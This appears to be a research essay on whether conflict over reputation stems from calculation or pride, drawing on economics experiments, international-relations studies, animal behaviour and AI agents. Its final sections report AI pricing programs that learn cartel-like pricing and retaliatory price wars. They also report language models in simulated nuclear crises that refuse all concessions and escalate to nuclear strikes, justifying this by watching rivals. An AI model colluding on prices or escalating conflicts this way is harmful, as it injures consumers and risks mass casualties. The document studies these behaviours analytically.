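The experimenters had fixed the human partners' offers in advance without telling the players, and the computer made the same offers. Half were even splits, and the rest gave the responder $3, $2 or $1. Players accepted every even split. They rejected offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them.

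The money was the same in both cases, so players minded a poor offer more because it came from a person. Sanfey and colleagues attribute this to emotion. Unfair offers from people activated the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger, disgust and pain, more than the same offers from the computer. Players whose insula was more active also rejected more of the unfair offers. With 19 players, these correlations are fairly weak evidence, and the insula responds to so many things that its activity can't show that anger caused the refusals.

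A rejection might also express a view about what the proposer deserves. Researchers have tried to separate this from anger with the impunity game, a variant in which a responder who refuses gives up their own share but leaves the proposer's untouched. In some experiments people hardly ever refuse, which suggests that they reject ultimatum offers to punish the proposer or even things out. In others a substantial minority refuse, even though this only makes the outcome more unequal.

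A dispassionate agent would have none of these motives, but only some of them resemble pride. A responder who dislikes inequality would turn down $2 out of $10 without feeling insulted. The ultimatum game is therefore evidence that people care about more than money, but weaker evidence that they care about honor.

People reject about half of low ultimatum offers when there is no future at stake, yet they almost never fight in the one-dispute chain-store game. One difference is the cost of retaliating. A responder who refuses $2 gives up only that amount and destroys $8 of the proposer's money, whereas a defender who fights gives up more than half of what they would have earned. A defender would also find it difficult to feel wronged by an entrant. An entrant who stays out earns 95 while the defender earns 300, so coming in makes the result more equal, and some entrants in Tingley and Walter's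 experiment complained that the game favored defenders.

Emotion seems to come into play when someone has been insulted or treated unfairly, not whenever someone stands to lose a dispute. An abstract contest over points gives people little to be angry about, so any fighting that remains probably comes from calculation. Real conflicts between people usually involve both emotion and calculation.

### What happens in the last round

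Defenders in the repeated chain-store game mostly gave way to the last entrant. This fits the structural explanation, since a reputation is useless by then. It also fits a psychological explanation in which proud defenders mind looking weak only when others can see. One player in the four-entrant game advised fighting the first three entrants and giving way to the last, because by then "no one's going to see the results of your action". Either a calculating or a proud defender could have given this advice.

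In the last round, the defender has neither later opponents nor an audience. An experimenter could separate their effects by letting spectators who will never play watch the final dispute, or by keeping later entrants ignorant of earlier disputes. Fighting for the spectators would indicate pride, and a calculating defender would have no reason to fight if later entrants would never hear about it. Johnson's students had a spectator who would never play, but they had only one dispute, so the size of her effect cannot be compared with that of future opponents.

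The small stakes are another difficulty. At Tingley and Walter's published exchange rate, a fight cost the defender about four and a half cents. Such small amounts make it cheap to fight for fun and give people little reason to think hard about the seventh entrant. Larger sums could reduce both the mistakes and the bravado, or make people care more about being cheated.

Nearly all of these players were students, but the evidence doesn't suggest that more powerful people are less emotional. A study summarized in National Affairs found that policy elites are more likely to reject low offers in ultimatum games, and that the more experienced among them make even higher demands. Tingley and Walter argue that Princeton undergraduates are a selected group too, and that leaders also vary in how well they grasp a strategic problem. They caution, however, that reputation building by students in a laboratory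 doesn't show that heads of state will do the same.

Experiments with human players cannot remove the players' pride. An experimenter can avoid insulting players, use neutral words and pay by results, but a person who fights an entrant for 90 points may still enjoy the fight. When a computer made the offers in the ultimatum game, there was no human motive behind them, but the player deciding whether to give way was always a person.

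## Evidence from states and their leaders

Governments fight over much higher stakes than the players in Tingley and Walter's experiment, for whom a fight cost four and a half cents. But researchers cannot assign governments to situations, so they have to rely on historical comparisons. Some studies compare governments or leaders who can expect different numbers of future disputes. If the structural explanation is right, those who expect more disputes should be less willing to give way. Another study compares leaders of the same country who grew up with different ideas about honor, which should matter if the psychological explanation is right.

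### Governments facing separatists

In the best-known comparison, Walter finds that governments concede less to separatists when many other groups may later claim valuable land. Bormann and Savun set out the underlying argument step by step in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*. It works like the chain-store game, except that a group that is refused may rebel, and the government then has a second chance to concede.

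The argument works only if governments refuse early challengers with later ones in mind, and later challengers take notice. In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, Walter (2006) argues that ethnic groups do take notice, and decide whether to challenge a government partly by looking at its earlier concessions.

Other researchers have failed to confirm either part. Bormann and Savun report that Sambanis, Germann and Schädel, using a new dataset of secessionist demands, found no support for the claim about governments. Forsberg found that in the years after the Cold War, groups were no more inclined to violence after other groups nearby had won concessions. The choice of cases may explain some of the disagreement, because Walter's data covered minorities at risk of discrimination, who may be more willing to rebel than other groups.

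Bormann and Savun's study covers ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. Granting one group autonomy led to more rebellions by others only if the government had granted it after fighting. Even then, the groups that rebelled were those with neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. Bormann and Savun give India as an example. In the 1950s Nehru's government made concessions only to movements that rejected violence, and many more groups demanded autonomy without organizing armed revolts. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists, and violent movements spread across the northeast.

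If this is right, a calculating government wouldn't have to fight its first challenger. It could settle with groups that have not taken up arms and refuse those that have. But the study covers only rebellions, and concessions to peaceful groups may still lead to many more peaceful demands, which could add up to a large loss.

Walter's comparison is limited because countries with many ethnic groups may differ from others in other ways too. Griffiths (2017), in *Who Counts?*, accepts that land can have economic, military or symbolic value, but points out that governments often fight long wars to keep land of little value. Reputation could explain those wars, but so could pride, since a province that looks worthless to an outsider may matter a great deal to a nation's identity.

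### Demands from rivals that may return

Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They include the American threat to the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. The list leaves out demands to accept something the challenger has already done, such as seizing an island.

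Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 such threats and found that targets resisted more when they expected further challenges. Challengers that were less able to make new demands got their way more often. This matches the bargaining argument made earlier, in which a strong opponent that is likely to return can meet more resistance than a weak one.

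Pride predicts this pattern less well. Sechser mentions the view that such demands are hard to accept because they humiliate the target. But giving way to a state that can never threaten you again is humiliating too, so a target that cared only about avoiding humiliation would have no reason to yield more readily to such a state.

However, calculation could explain the result in another way. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a demand succeeds only if the target believes both that refusal will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint. Power makes the threat more believable but the promise of restraint less believable. A target might therefore resist a powerful challenger because it doesn't expect restraint in return for a concession, even if the challenger would learn nothing from it. The evidence comes from a survey in which Americans responded to an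 imaginary dispute with China, so it doesn't show that the 210 targets reasoned this way.

Challengers also choose their targets. A state that knows it will have only one chance may demand less or wait until it is sure to succeed. It would then succeed more often, whatever the target thought about reputation.

### Leaders early and late in office

Comparing the same leader at different times avoids many of the differences between countries. Dafoe argues that leaders have the most reason to build a reputation when they first take office. They have more disputes ahead of them, and observers know less about them, so each action changes their reputation more.

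Dafoe used a mathematical model to predict how leaders who care more about reputation behave. The model assumes that once a dispute involves a threat or a show of force, backing down brings an extra loss. Leaders for whom this loss is larger should be more likely to use force and hold out longer. Their disputes should therefore kill more people, and they should win more of them because the other side is more likely to give up first. Dafoe also predicted, separately from the model, that such leaders should be more likely to keep their promises to allies.

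The data cover militarized disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The table shows Dafoe's estimates of how much a leader's behavior changes after ten more years in office.

| Outcome | Starting point | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force in a dispute | Just under half of disputes | Down 4.5 percentage points |
| Length of a dispute | 150 days | Down 18 days |
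| Deaths in a dispute | 500 to 1,000 | Down about 70 |
| Victory | 10% of disputes | Down 1 percentage point |
| Breaking an alliance commitment | 1% | Up 2.5 percentage points |

All five changes are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for them is uneven. The fall in the use of force is statistically strong and is based on 465 leaders. The changes in duration and victory are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the full sample, even though Dafoe tested only for changes in the predicted direction, which makes the test easier to pass. The alliance result is based on only 48 leaders.

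Experience doesn't easily explain the pattern, since it should help leaders win more disputes over time. Elections don't explain it well either, since the changes are larger in autocracies. New leaders might also use foreign conflicts to secure their position at home, but this should stop after the first few years, whereas the use of force keeps declining after the fourth year.

Comparing leaders with themselves still doesn't control for aging or for changes in the world over a decade. Most of the estimated changes are larger for leaders who took office after age 50, which fits Dafoe's argument that they have less time ahead of them. Older leaders becoming tired or cautious could also explain this pattern.

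The study favors the structural explanation, because a leader's character presumably changes less than their prospects do. But it doesn't rule out pride. Dafoe points out that leaders who want respect for its own sake would also relax once their reputation was settled, because another dispute would hardly change what others thought of them. The pattern is harder to explain if leaders refuse to back down on principle, since a principle should matter as much in the last year as in the first.

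### Presidents from a culture of honor

About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, where Nisbett and Cohen found a culture that values violence in defense of honor. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) asked whether the United States behaved differently in disputes under these presidents. They expected Southern presidents to lose more by backing down, so they predicted the same four effects as for new leaders: more force, longer disputes, more deaths and more victories.

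An earlier version of the comparison, in Dafoe's dissertation, covers 192 disputes between 1816 and 2001 in which the United States faced one other country, 64 of them under Southern presidents. Under these presidents, the United States was nearly twice as likely to use force and nearly three times as likely to win, and disputes lasted almost twice as long. There was too little data to test the prediction about deaths.

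These differences are large, but they come from only 11 Southern presidents and 23 others. Disputes under the same president are not independent, so the number of presidents matters more than the number of disputes. To allow for this, Dafoe and Caughey randomly shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents and counted how often the resulting differences were as large as the real ones. For the three outcomes together, this happened about 3% of the time.

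They then tried many variations, such as comparing Southerners only with similar presidents or classifying Harry Truman and George W. Bush differently. Across 48 versions of the analysis, random shuffling produced differences as large as the real ones between 1.5% and 15% of the time, so the evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming.

Dafoe and Caughey also considered whether other features of the South could explain the result. Racism might have led Southern presidents into more conflicts with non-white countries, but these countries made up a slightly smaller share of opponents under Southerners than under other presidents. The result holds when they compare presidents of the same party or with similar military service. A simple liking for war doesn't explain it well, because Southern and other presidents entered disputes at the same rate, about 1.6 a year.

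In the study, firmness went with winning more disputes but not with having fewer of them, and having fewer is the main benefit a reputation is supposed to bring. Southern presidents' firmness may still have frightened some rivals away, while their own readiness to stand up to rivals led to enough other disputes to make up the difference.

These presidents may have acted as they did because they had learned as children to find backing down shameful. But Dafoe lists several other reasons why a leader from an honor culture might behave this way, including a different belief about what a retreat would signal to others. Such beliefs could lead two presidents to act differently even if neither felt shame. Suppose each would lose 1 by giving in to a demand and 3 by resisting it, and both expect resistance to prevent later demands. If one thinks giving in will bring three more demands like the first,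 that president expects to lose 4 by giving in and should resist. If the other expects only one more, that president expects to lose 2 and should give in.

People could plausibly learn such a belief by growing up in the South. Cohen and Leung note in *Virtue and Virility* that honor cultures often treat readiness to fight and good character as a single quality, while other cultures separate them. People raised in an honor culture might therefore expect a retreat to make others doubt their honesty as well as their toughness. That expectation would be accurate in a Southern town but might be mistaken in foreign affairs.

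Lyndon Johnson's reasons for staying in Vietnam combine the two motives. He said that a commitment dishonored there would be "dishonored in forty other alliances or more", which is Schelling's argument about linked commitments in the language of honor. Dafoe and Caughey compare Johnson with John F. Kennedy, and Dafoe cites the historian Fredrik Logevall's view that Kennedy would not have escalated the war, partly because he did not see it as a test of his manliness. That could be right, but it is difficult to test a claim about what Kennedy would have done.

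### Do observers learn from past conduct?

Fighting for reputation makes sense only if observers judge states by what they have done before. Several scholars who examined the records of past governments found little sign that observers do this.

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in less important regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offered a psychological reason. People tend to explain an opponent's welcome behavior by its circumstances and its unwelcome behavior by its character. So when an opponent retreats, they tend to think it had little choice and don't come to see it as weak.

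Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how the Nazis judged Britain and France in 1939, how American and British officials judged Khrushchev during the Berlin crises, and how Americans judged the Soviets during the Cuban missile crisis. In each case the other side had failed to carry out earlier threats. Officials seldom mentioned this and mostly discussed military power and the interests at stake. Press concluded that countries fighting for a reputation had "wasted vast sums of money and, much worse, thousands of lives".

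If Press is right, a clear-headed agent shouldn't copy leaders who fight for reputation. For the agent that loses 3 by defending an item worth 1, a fight that deters none of the watching rivals is a loss. The long human record of such fights would then be evidence of pride, or of a mistake many leaders have made. An AI system that learned from that record might repeat the mistake even if it had no pride.

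Mercer's theory leaves more room for reputation than Press's does. In his account, rivals attribute an opponent's firmness to character because they find it unwelcome. A state could therefore gain a reputation for resolve by fighting, even if it could not gain one for weakness by retreating. Only the difference between what rivals expect after a fight and what they expect after a retreat matters to a calculating agent, and Mercer's theory still predicts one.

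Dafoe objects that Press looked only at leaders who had already failed to carry out their threats. Perhaps carrying out threats makes observers expect more firmness than power and interests alone would suggest, while failing to do so only makes them judge by power and interests again. This would also explain Press's findings. Testing it would require studying leaders who had carried out their threats as well. If this explanation is right, a state without any special reputation would lose nothing by backing down, even if its leaders worry that it would.

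The lack of references to past conduct in the records may also be misleading. Officials may not write down what everyone in the room takes for granted, and they may have learned from past conduct without mentioning it. An official may note that an opponent cares deeply about a territory, and think so because the opponent once fought for it, but a historian would count the note as a judgment about interests.

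Another reply is that reputation matters most before a crisis begins. *What American Credibility Myth?*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that a state considering a challenge has to rely on the target's past conduct, because asking the target would reveal the challenger's plans. Once the crisis starts, diplomacy and troop movements provide newer information.

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, expected Britain not to fight, partly because it had given way over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia. Argentine leaders discussed this before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis itself would miss it. Britain fought and won. Its past conduct had influenced Argentina's decision but was a poor guide to what Britain would do.

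Studies of crises also leave out the cases where reputation worked best. If rivals think a state will fight, they may never challenge it, and then there is no crisis to study.

Dafoe adds that an effect could be important yet too small for historians to detect. He doubts that anyone can read a leader's beliefs from documents to within five percentage points. If a fight makes each of 100 later demands three percentage points less likely, and each demand would take 1 from the agent, the fight saves 3 on average. That equals the agent's loss from fighting in the example. A great power may face that many disputes, but an agent with ten rivals would need a much larger effect to recover that loss.

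He also thinks it would be surprising if so many leaders in so many periods were wrong about reputation. This argument is weaker, because people who hate to look weak would tend to believe that looking weak is dangerous.

### Evidence on who gets challenged

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo looked at which states other states challenged in militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001, so they did not have to infer what leaders were thinking. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and they assumed that this reputation faded to nothing over ten years.

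A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for a decade. Some states get into more disputes, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. The risk was still more than twice as high after the researchers adjusted for this. Victories had the opposite effect. States that had not won a dispute by force in the past ten years were 50% more likely to be challenged than states that had won one the year before.

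They also asked how far reputations spread.

- States that had no part in the original dispute also took notice. Yielding raised the risk of a challenge from them by about 60%.
- Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, though such challenges are rare to begin with. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant.
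- A change of leader did not clear a state's record.

These findings are the best evidence that observers learn from conduct, but they don't prove it. A state might yield because of a vulnerability that the data don't capture, and rivals might challenge it for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accounted for lasting differences between pairs of states by comparing each pair with itself over time, and the effect remained. A sudden weakness, such as a political crisis at home, could still cause both the retreat and the challenge.

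The finding on leaders seems to conflict with Dafoe's study of time in office. If a successor inherits the country's reputation, a leader who cared only about the country would have as much reason to defend that reputation in the last year as in the first. The decline that Dafoe found would make sense if leaders cared mostly about their own time in power, or if their personal reputations also mattered.

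Opinion has moved toward Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's position. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a 2020 review of recent books, describes them as an important step toward consensus that reputation matters and as helping to specify when it does. Evidence published in 2024 suggests that mobilizing troops during a crisis makes a threat more effective mainly by changing the local balance of power. This fits the idea that reputation has most of its effect before a crisis.

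### Can the record separate calculation from pride?

Fighting does seem to depend on the prospect of future disputes, as the structural explanation predicts. Sechser's result is the clearest case, because a target that resisted only out of humiliation would have no obvious reason to care whether the challenger could return. But every decision in these studies came from people who could feel humiliated. Leaders may feel that their honor is at stake precisely when a retreat would invite further demands. If so, the prospect of future disputes could lead to more fighting only because it makes leaders angry, and it might have no effect on an agent that cannot be angry.

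A Southern upbringing nearly doubles the use of force, while ten more years in office reduce it by about a tenth. This comparison could understate the effect of incentives relative to culture, because it captures only a small change in incentives. A leader with ten years in office often has several more to come, and may also care about the country's reputation after leaving. The difference between having a future and having none could have a much larger effect.

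A more informative test would combine the two comparisons by checking whether Southern presidents also became more willing to back down toward the end of their time in office. If they stood firm even then, when they had little left to gain, that would point to pride or principle. If their firmness faded faster than other presidents', that would suggest they put a higher value on the future benefits of a reputation. The 64 disputes spread over 11 Southern presidents are too few to tell.

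## Evidence from animals, companies and pricing algorithms

The students in laboratory experiments and the presidents in the historical record can feel humiliated, so neither group can show what a party without pride would do. Animals, companies and computer programs come closer to lacking pride. Animals have no code of honor, though some may feel something like anger. A company has no feelings, but the people who run it do. A simple pricing program has nothing resembling a feeling. If fighting for reputation results from the situation rather than from pride, at least some of these actors should fight rivals harder when later rivals can learn how they responded to earlier ones.

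### Animals that watch each other fight

In 1998 the biologists Oliveira, McGregor and Latruffe published experiments on Siamese fighting fish that watch their neighbors fight. The onlookers were slower to attack a male they had seen win, according to Braga Goncalves and Radford (2022) in *Intraspecific variation in audience effects during outgroup conflict*. A winner therefore gets the prize and may also deter its next rival.

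Biologists call this eavesdropping, and many researchers expected it to make fights rarer, since onlookers could avoid dangerous opponents. In 2001 Rufus Johnstone built a model in which it made fights more common. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) restates the model and then extends it. In the model, animals from a very large population meet in pairs over a prize worth *v*, and each either escalates or gives way. If only one escalates, it takes the prize without a fight. If neither does, each has an even chance of getting it. If both do, they fight, one wins at random, and the other loses *c*, which is greater than *v*. No two animals meet twice, so frightening the present opponent has no later benefit.

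Each animal inherits one of three strategies. Hawks always escalate and doves never do. Eavesdroppers escalate against an animal that lost its last encounter and give way to one that won. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common until all three have equal payoffs.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the loser of a fight loses 2. Without eavesdroppers, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and a quarter of encounters turn into fights. With eavesdroppers, Baker and colleagues' formulas give 50% hawks, 40% eavesdroppers and 10% doves, and about 44% of encounters turn into fights. The average animal's gain per encounter falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

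The extra fighting occurs because a victory can also help the winner in its next encounter. A hawk has a 40% chance of meeting an eavesdropper next. If the hawk won its last fight, the eavesdropper gives way and the hawk gains 1. If it lost, the two fight, which is worth −0.5 to the hawk on average. A win therefore adds an average of 0.6 in the next encounter (40% of the 1.5 difference), on top of the prize of 1. Johnstone wrote that reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource", according to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*.

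In Johnstone's model all animals are equally strong, so a record of winning is a reputation for resolve, showing only how readily an animal escalates. In the model's example, hawks had won their last encounter 69% of the time and doves 6%.

*Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) models groups of three animals that differ in strength. The stronger animal always wins a fight, but fighting harms both animals. Onlookers learn who is strong, and fights become rarer. If strengths are evenly spread and a fight harms each animal as much as winning benefits it, an animal should escalate against a stranger if it is among the strongest third. After winning a fight, it should escalate against an animal it has seen win only if it is among the strongest 7%.

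So an audience can encourage or discourage fighting, depending on whether a victory mainly shows willingness or strength. Software agents with public abilities but private willingness to fight would be closer to Johnstone's animals.

Two of Baker and colleagues' extensions also matter for software. If eavesdroppers often misread who won, fighting falls back toward its level without eavesdroppers. If animals mostly meet others that have inherited the same strategy, doves take over and fighting disappears. Fighting might also disappear in a market where an AI model mostly met its own copies, if developers kept whichever version earned the most.

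### Which audiences make animals fight harder

Braga Goncalves and Radford tested the effect of an audience on 15 groups of daffodil cichlids, small fish that defend a territory together. They placed an unfamiliar female behind a transparent partition in each group's tank for ten minutes, once with familiar neighbors watching and once with the neighbors out of sight. With neighbors watching, the groups attacked and displayed more and spent more time on defense. The intruder behaved about the same both times, so her behavior doesn't explain the difference. But she and the neighbors were on the same side of the tank, so some displays may have been aimed at the neighbors.

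*Social Context Influences Aggressive and Courtship Behavior in a Cichlid Fish* (Desjardins, Hofmann and Fernald, 2012) reports an experiment in which pairs of males of another cichlid species threatened each other through a clear barrier. The males attacked less when a dominant male four times their size was watching, and more when the onlooker was a female ready to lay eggs. An onlooking male of their own size did not change the number of attacks and slightly reduced the displays. Johnstone's model suggests that animals should be more aggressive in front of a likely future rival, but these fish were not.

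Monkeys may react to powerful onlookers in the opposite way. Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2025), in *Audience effects in sooty mangabey agonistic behavior*, followed wild mangabeys in Ivory Coast and analyzed 887 encounters, of which 359 were aggressive. The odds of aggression roughly doubled when a higher-ranking animal was nearby, and aggression was also more likely with larger audiences. The presence of friends made no difference. The researchers suggest that the aggressors may have been advertising themselves, but they had no data on whether the onlookers later treated them better. They also say that high-ranking onlookers might just make monkeys anxious.

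Experience also affects how crickets respond to an audience. Wild-caught crickets fought harder when another cricket was watching, while crickets raised in a laboratory fought the same whether or not one was watching, according to Scientific American's *Crickets dance differently with an audience*.

These studies make it unlikely that fighting for an audience requires a human idea of honor. But a cricket presumably doesn't estimate the value of its future encounters. Natural selection and experience have given it a tendency to fight harder in front of others, and that tendency may work through something like anger or fear. Animals are therefore better evidence about AI systems that acquire habits by trial and error than about agents that reason through each decision.

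### Companies that sue

Engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, so a technology company can lose knowledge to many rivals at once. It can discourage this by suing over patents. A suit over one departing engineer can cost more than the value of the knowledge it protects and still be worthwhile if it persuades enough colleagues to stay.

In *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (2009), Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis studied a reputation for tough patent enforcement as a tool for keeping knowledge inside the company. In *Job Hopping in the Shadow of Patent Enforcement* (2013), the same researchers followed inventors in the American semiconductor industry and measured each company's reputation by how much it had already sued over patents. Inventors at companies that had sued more were less likely to leave for another company in the industry, and the mix of people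 who did leave was also different.

If the suits caused this, employees were learning from disputes they had no part in, much as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that uninvolved states do. But companies that sue a lot may also own more valuable patents, or pay better because they have more to protect, and either could keep people from leaving.

A company can benefit from a reputation for suing without having sued to get one. A founder who feels betrayed by a former protégé may sue out of anger and gain the reputation by accident. Budgets, lawyers and shareholders probably make it harder to act on anger alone in a company than in a private quarrel, but people with pride still make the decision. A better test would compare the same company's lawsuits before and after a change of leadership. If it kept suing at the same rate after a combative founder left, and sued more when it had more engineers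 to lose, calculation would explain the lawsuits better than anger.

### How a simple program learns to punish

Researchers know exactly what a pricing program is designed to maximize. In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello reported on pairs of programs that each set prices for one of two competing firms. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning.

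Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow, with later profits counting for somewhat less. After every period the program adjusts the cell it used, based on the profit it just made and the highest estimate in the row it has moved to. At first it often tries prices at random, and over time it settles on the prices with the highest estimates.

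This procedure has no rules for cooperation or punishment, but the programs learned both. They kept prices above the competitive level, and when one undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in response. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran similar programs in the same game and found that the retaliatory cut was about 1.3 times the size of the original. The firm that cut first ended up worse off.

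A seller interested only in current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut, depending on the prices. The program lowers its price by 130% of the cut, which gives up some current profit. It does this without any representation of having been wronged, because its table has come to show a higher estimated profit, including later profits, for a low price after a rival's cut than for a high one.

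This is the clearest case of a dispassionate agent accepting a loss now to change a rival's behavior later. How widely it applies is disputed, and some economists attribute the high prices to quirks of the learning method. In a simulated trading market, Tran and Yu's Q-learning programs moved 86% of the way from competitive behavior to that of a cartel, a group of competitors who limit competition to share a monopolist's profits. Yet when one program deviated from this behavior, it profited and the other didn't react. The programs had abandoned aggressive trades because random noise in the market made those trades look bad in early trials.

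Other learning methods often don't keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. Of the 21 pairings that excluded one method that tends to get stuck near the highest price, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods.

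### Testing language models by forcing a price cut

We can't tell from high prices alone whether a seller would punish a rival's price cut. Two sellers may charge the same high price because each fears the other would retaliate, or because both misjudge the market in the same way. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, including each agent's history, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's later prices is a response to the cut.

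They ran this test on language models that had only received instructions and on small models they had trained further. In the test, the trained models played against copies of themselves.

| Seller | How much of a rival's price cut it followed | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 130% | No |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 101% | Unclear |
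| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against its own copies | 0% | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that kept undercutting | 100% | No, in four of nine runs |

Of the nine language models that set prices on instructions alone, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished, and even its prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. In the trading market, no model punished unless its instructions told it to. The open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, while GPT-5.2, which did retaliate, wrote about them in 46%. What a model writes about retaliation is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a market or a simulated military crisis.

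None of these models is among today's strongest, and newer ones may punish more readily. With the small models, however, researchers can closely study how training produces punishment or fails to.

When trained against a rival that copied its last price, Qwen3-0.6B learned to keep its price high, because the rival matched every cut and this hurt its profit. It never learned to respond to a cut, since this rival never cut first. When trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to copy the lower price. Models trained either way earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when they played copies of themselves. But between copies trained against the price-copying rival, a firm that cut its price by 10% gained, and the other firm did not respond.

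Copying a rival's price cut was also a weak punishment, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A price war, in which the model priced well below both the rival's cut price and the competitive price, would have been a costlier response but a more effective one during training. It would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods and, early in a session, earned the model more than copying. But the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times per training run, out of about 40,000 responses to undercutting, which was too few for it to learn that price wars were profitable. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much practice as the language model, but in only one of 50 with the same amount.

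Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars on its own, although in three it did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had inserted one.

A language model can have a good reason to fight and still not do it, because it rarely tries fighting during training. An idealized dispassionate agent would work out the benefit without having to discover it by chance. Current AI agents may be less warlike than that agent in unfamiliar disputes, but much more warlike if their training happens to include examples of fighting that brought a benefit.

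### One rival or many onlookers

A program that punishes its only competitor is not yet fighting for reputation as states or chain stores might. Its table covers two firms and their latest prices, so all the benefit of a price war comes from the firm that started the dispute. In Johnstone's model, by contrast, the animals never meet the same opponent twice, so all the later benefit of a victory comes from other animals.

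For an ideal player, facing one challenger repeatedly can be equivalent to facing many in turn, as in Kreps and Wilson's one-sided game. For real programs the difference is large. A program that learns to punish needs to connect its own low price with one rival's next move. Fighting to impress others also requires the others to see the dispute and treat it as a sign of how the program will behave toward them. Most studies of pricing algorithms have only two firms, so they can't show whether programs fight to impress others.

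Whether pricing programs could fight for reputation may depend on how companies set them up. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high against their own copies when they saw the full record of past prices, including the rival's, and chose a new price every period. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and revised their plans every 25 periods, moved toward competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues did not force price cuts as Tran and Yu did, so the high prices don't prove that the models would have punished a rival. But an agent that sees only its own profits can't learn how a rival treated others, so fighting to impress it would be pointless.

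Tran and Yu's method could directly test whether a seller fights for reputation. A researcher could have one seller face eight possible entrants in turn, force an early one to enter, and compare how the seller responds when the later entrants can see the outcome with how it responds when they can't. A seller fighting for reputation would fight harder when they can see it. The researcher could then check whether the later entrants stayed out, because a seller would waste money by fighting in front of entrants that ignore the outcome.

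## Simulated conflicts between language models

Unlike sellers in pricing experiments, the leaders that language models play in simulated wars have allies, territory and public standing to lose. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and they often write that they must not look weak. They could be calculating how to deal with future rivals, imitating how people write about war, or repeating something the experimenter told them.

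### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army.

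On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a public signal and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once, and afterward each saw what the other had announced and done.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from symbolic ones to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The rest ranged from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that took the more extreme action, and a bigger gap between the two actions moved more territory. A side that gained five points of territory won outright. Otherwise the game ran for 40 turns or until a deadline.

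The models sometimes de-escalated by becoming less violent, but none of them chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Claude chose an action at least as extreme as a tactical nuclear strike in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation made its action more extreme than the one it had chosen.

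Opponents seldom de-escalated after nuclear actions. They did so after 25% of all such actions, counting everything from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" upward, and after 18% of those at or above a tactical strike. The 25% figure would be more informative alongside the rate for conventional actions. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" were about as ineffective, with 27% of 285 leading to de-escalation on the next turn.

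### The rivals who were not there

The models often justified escalation by citing outsiders who were watching. In a game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. In another game, Claude wrote that it could not afford to appear weak while regional and global powers were watching. This is Schelling's argument about linked commitments, which concerns what others will conclude rather than how humiliation feels.

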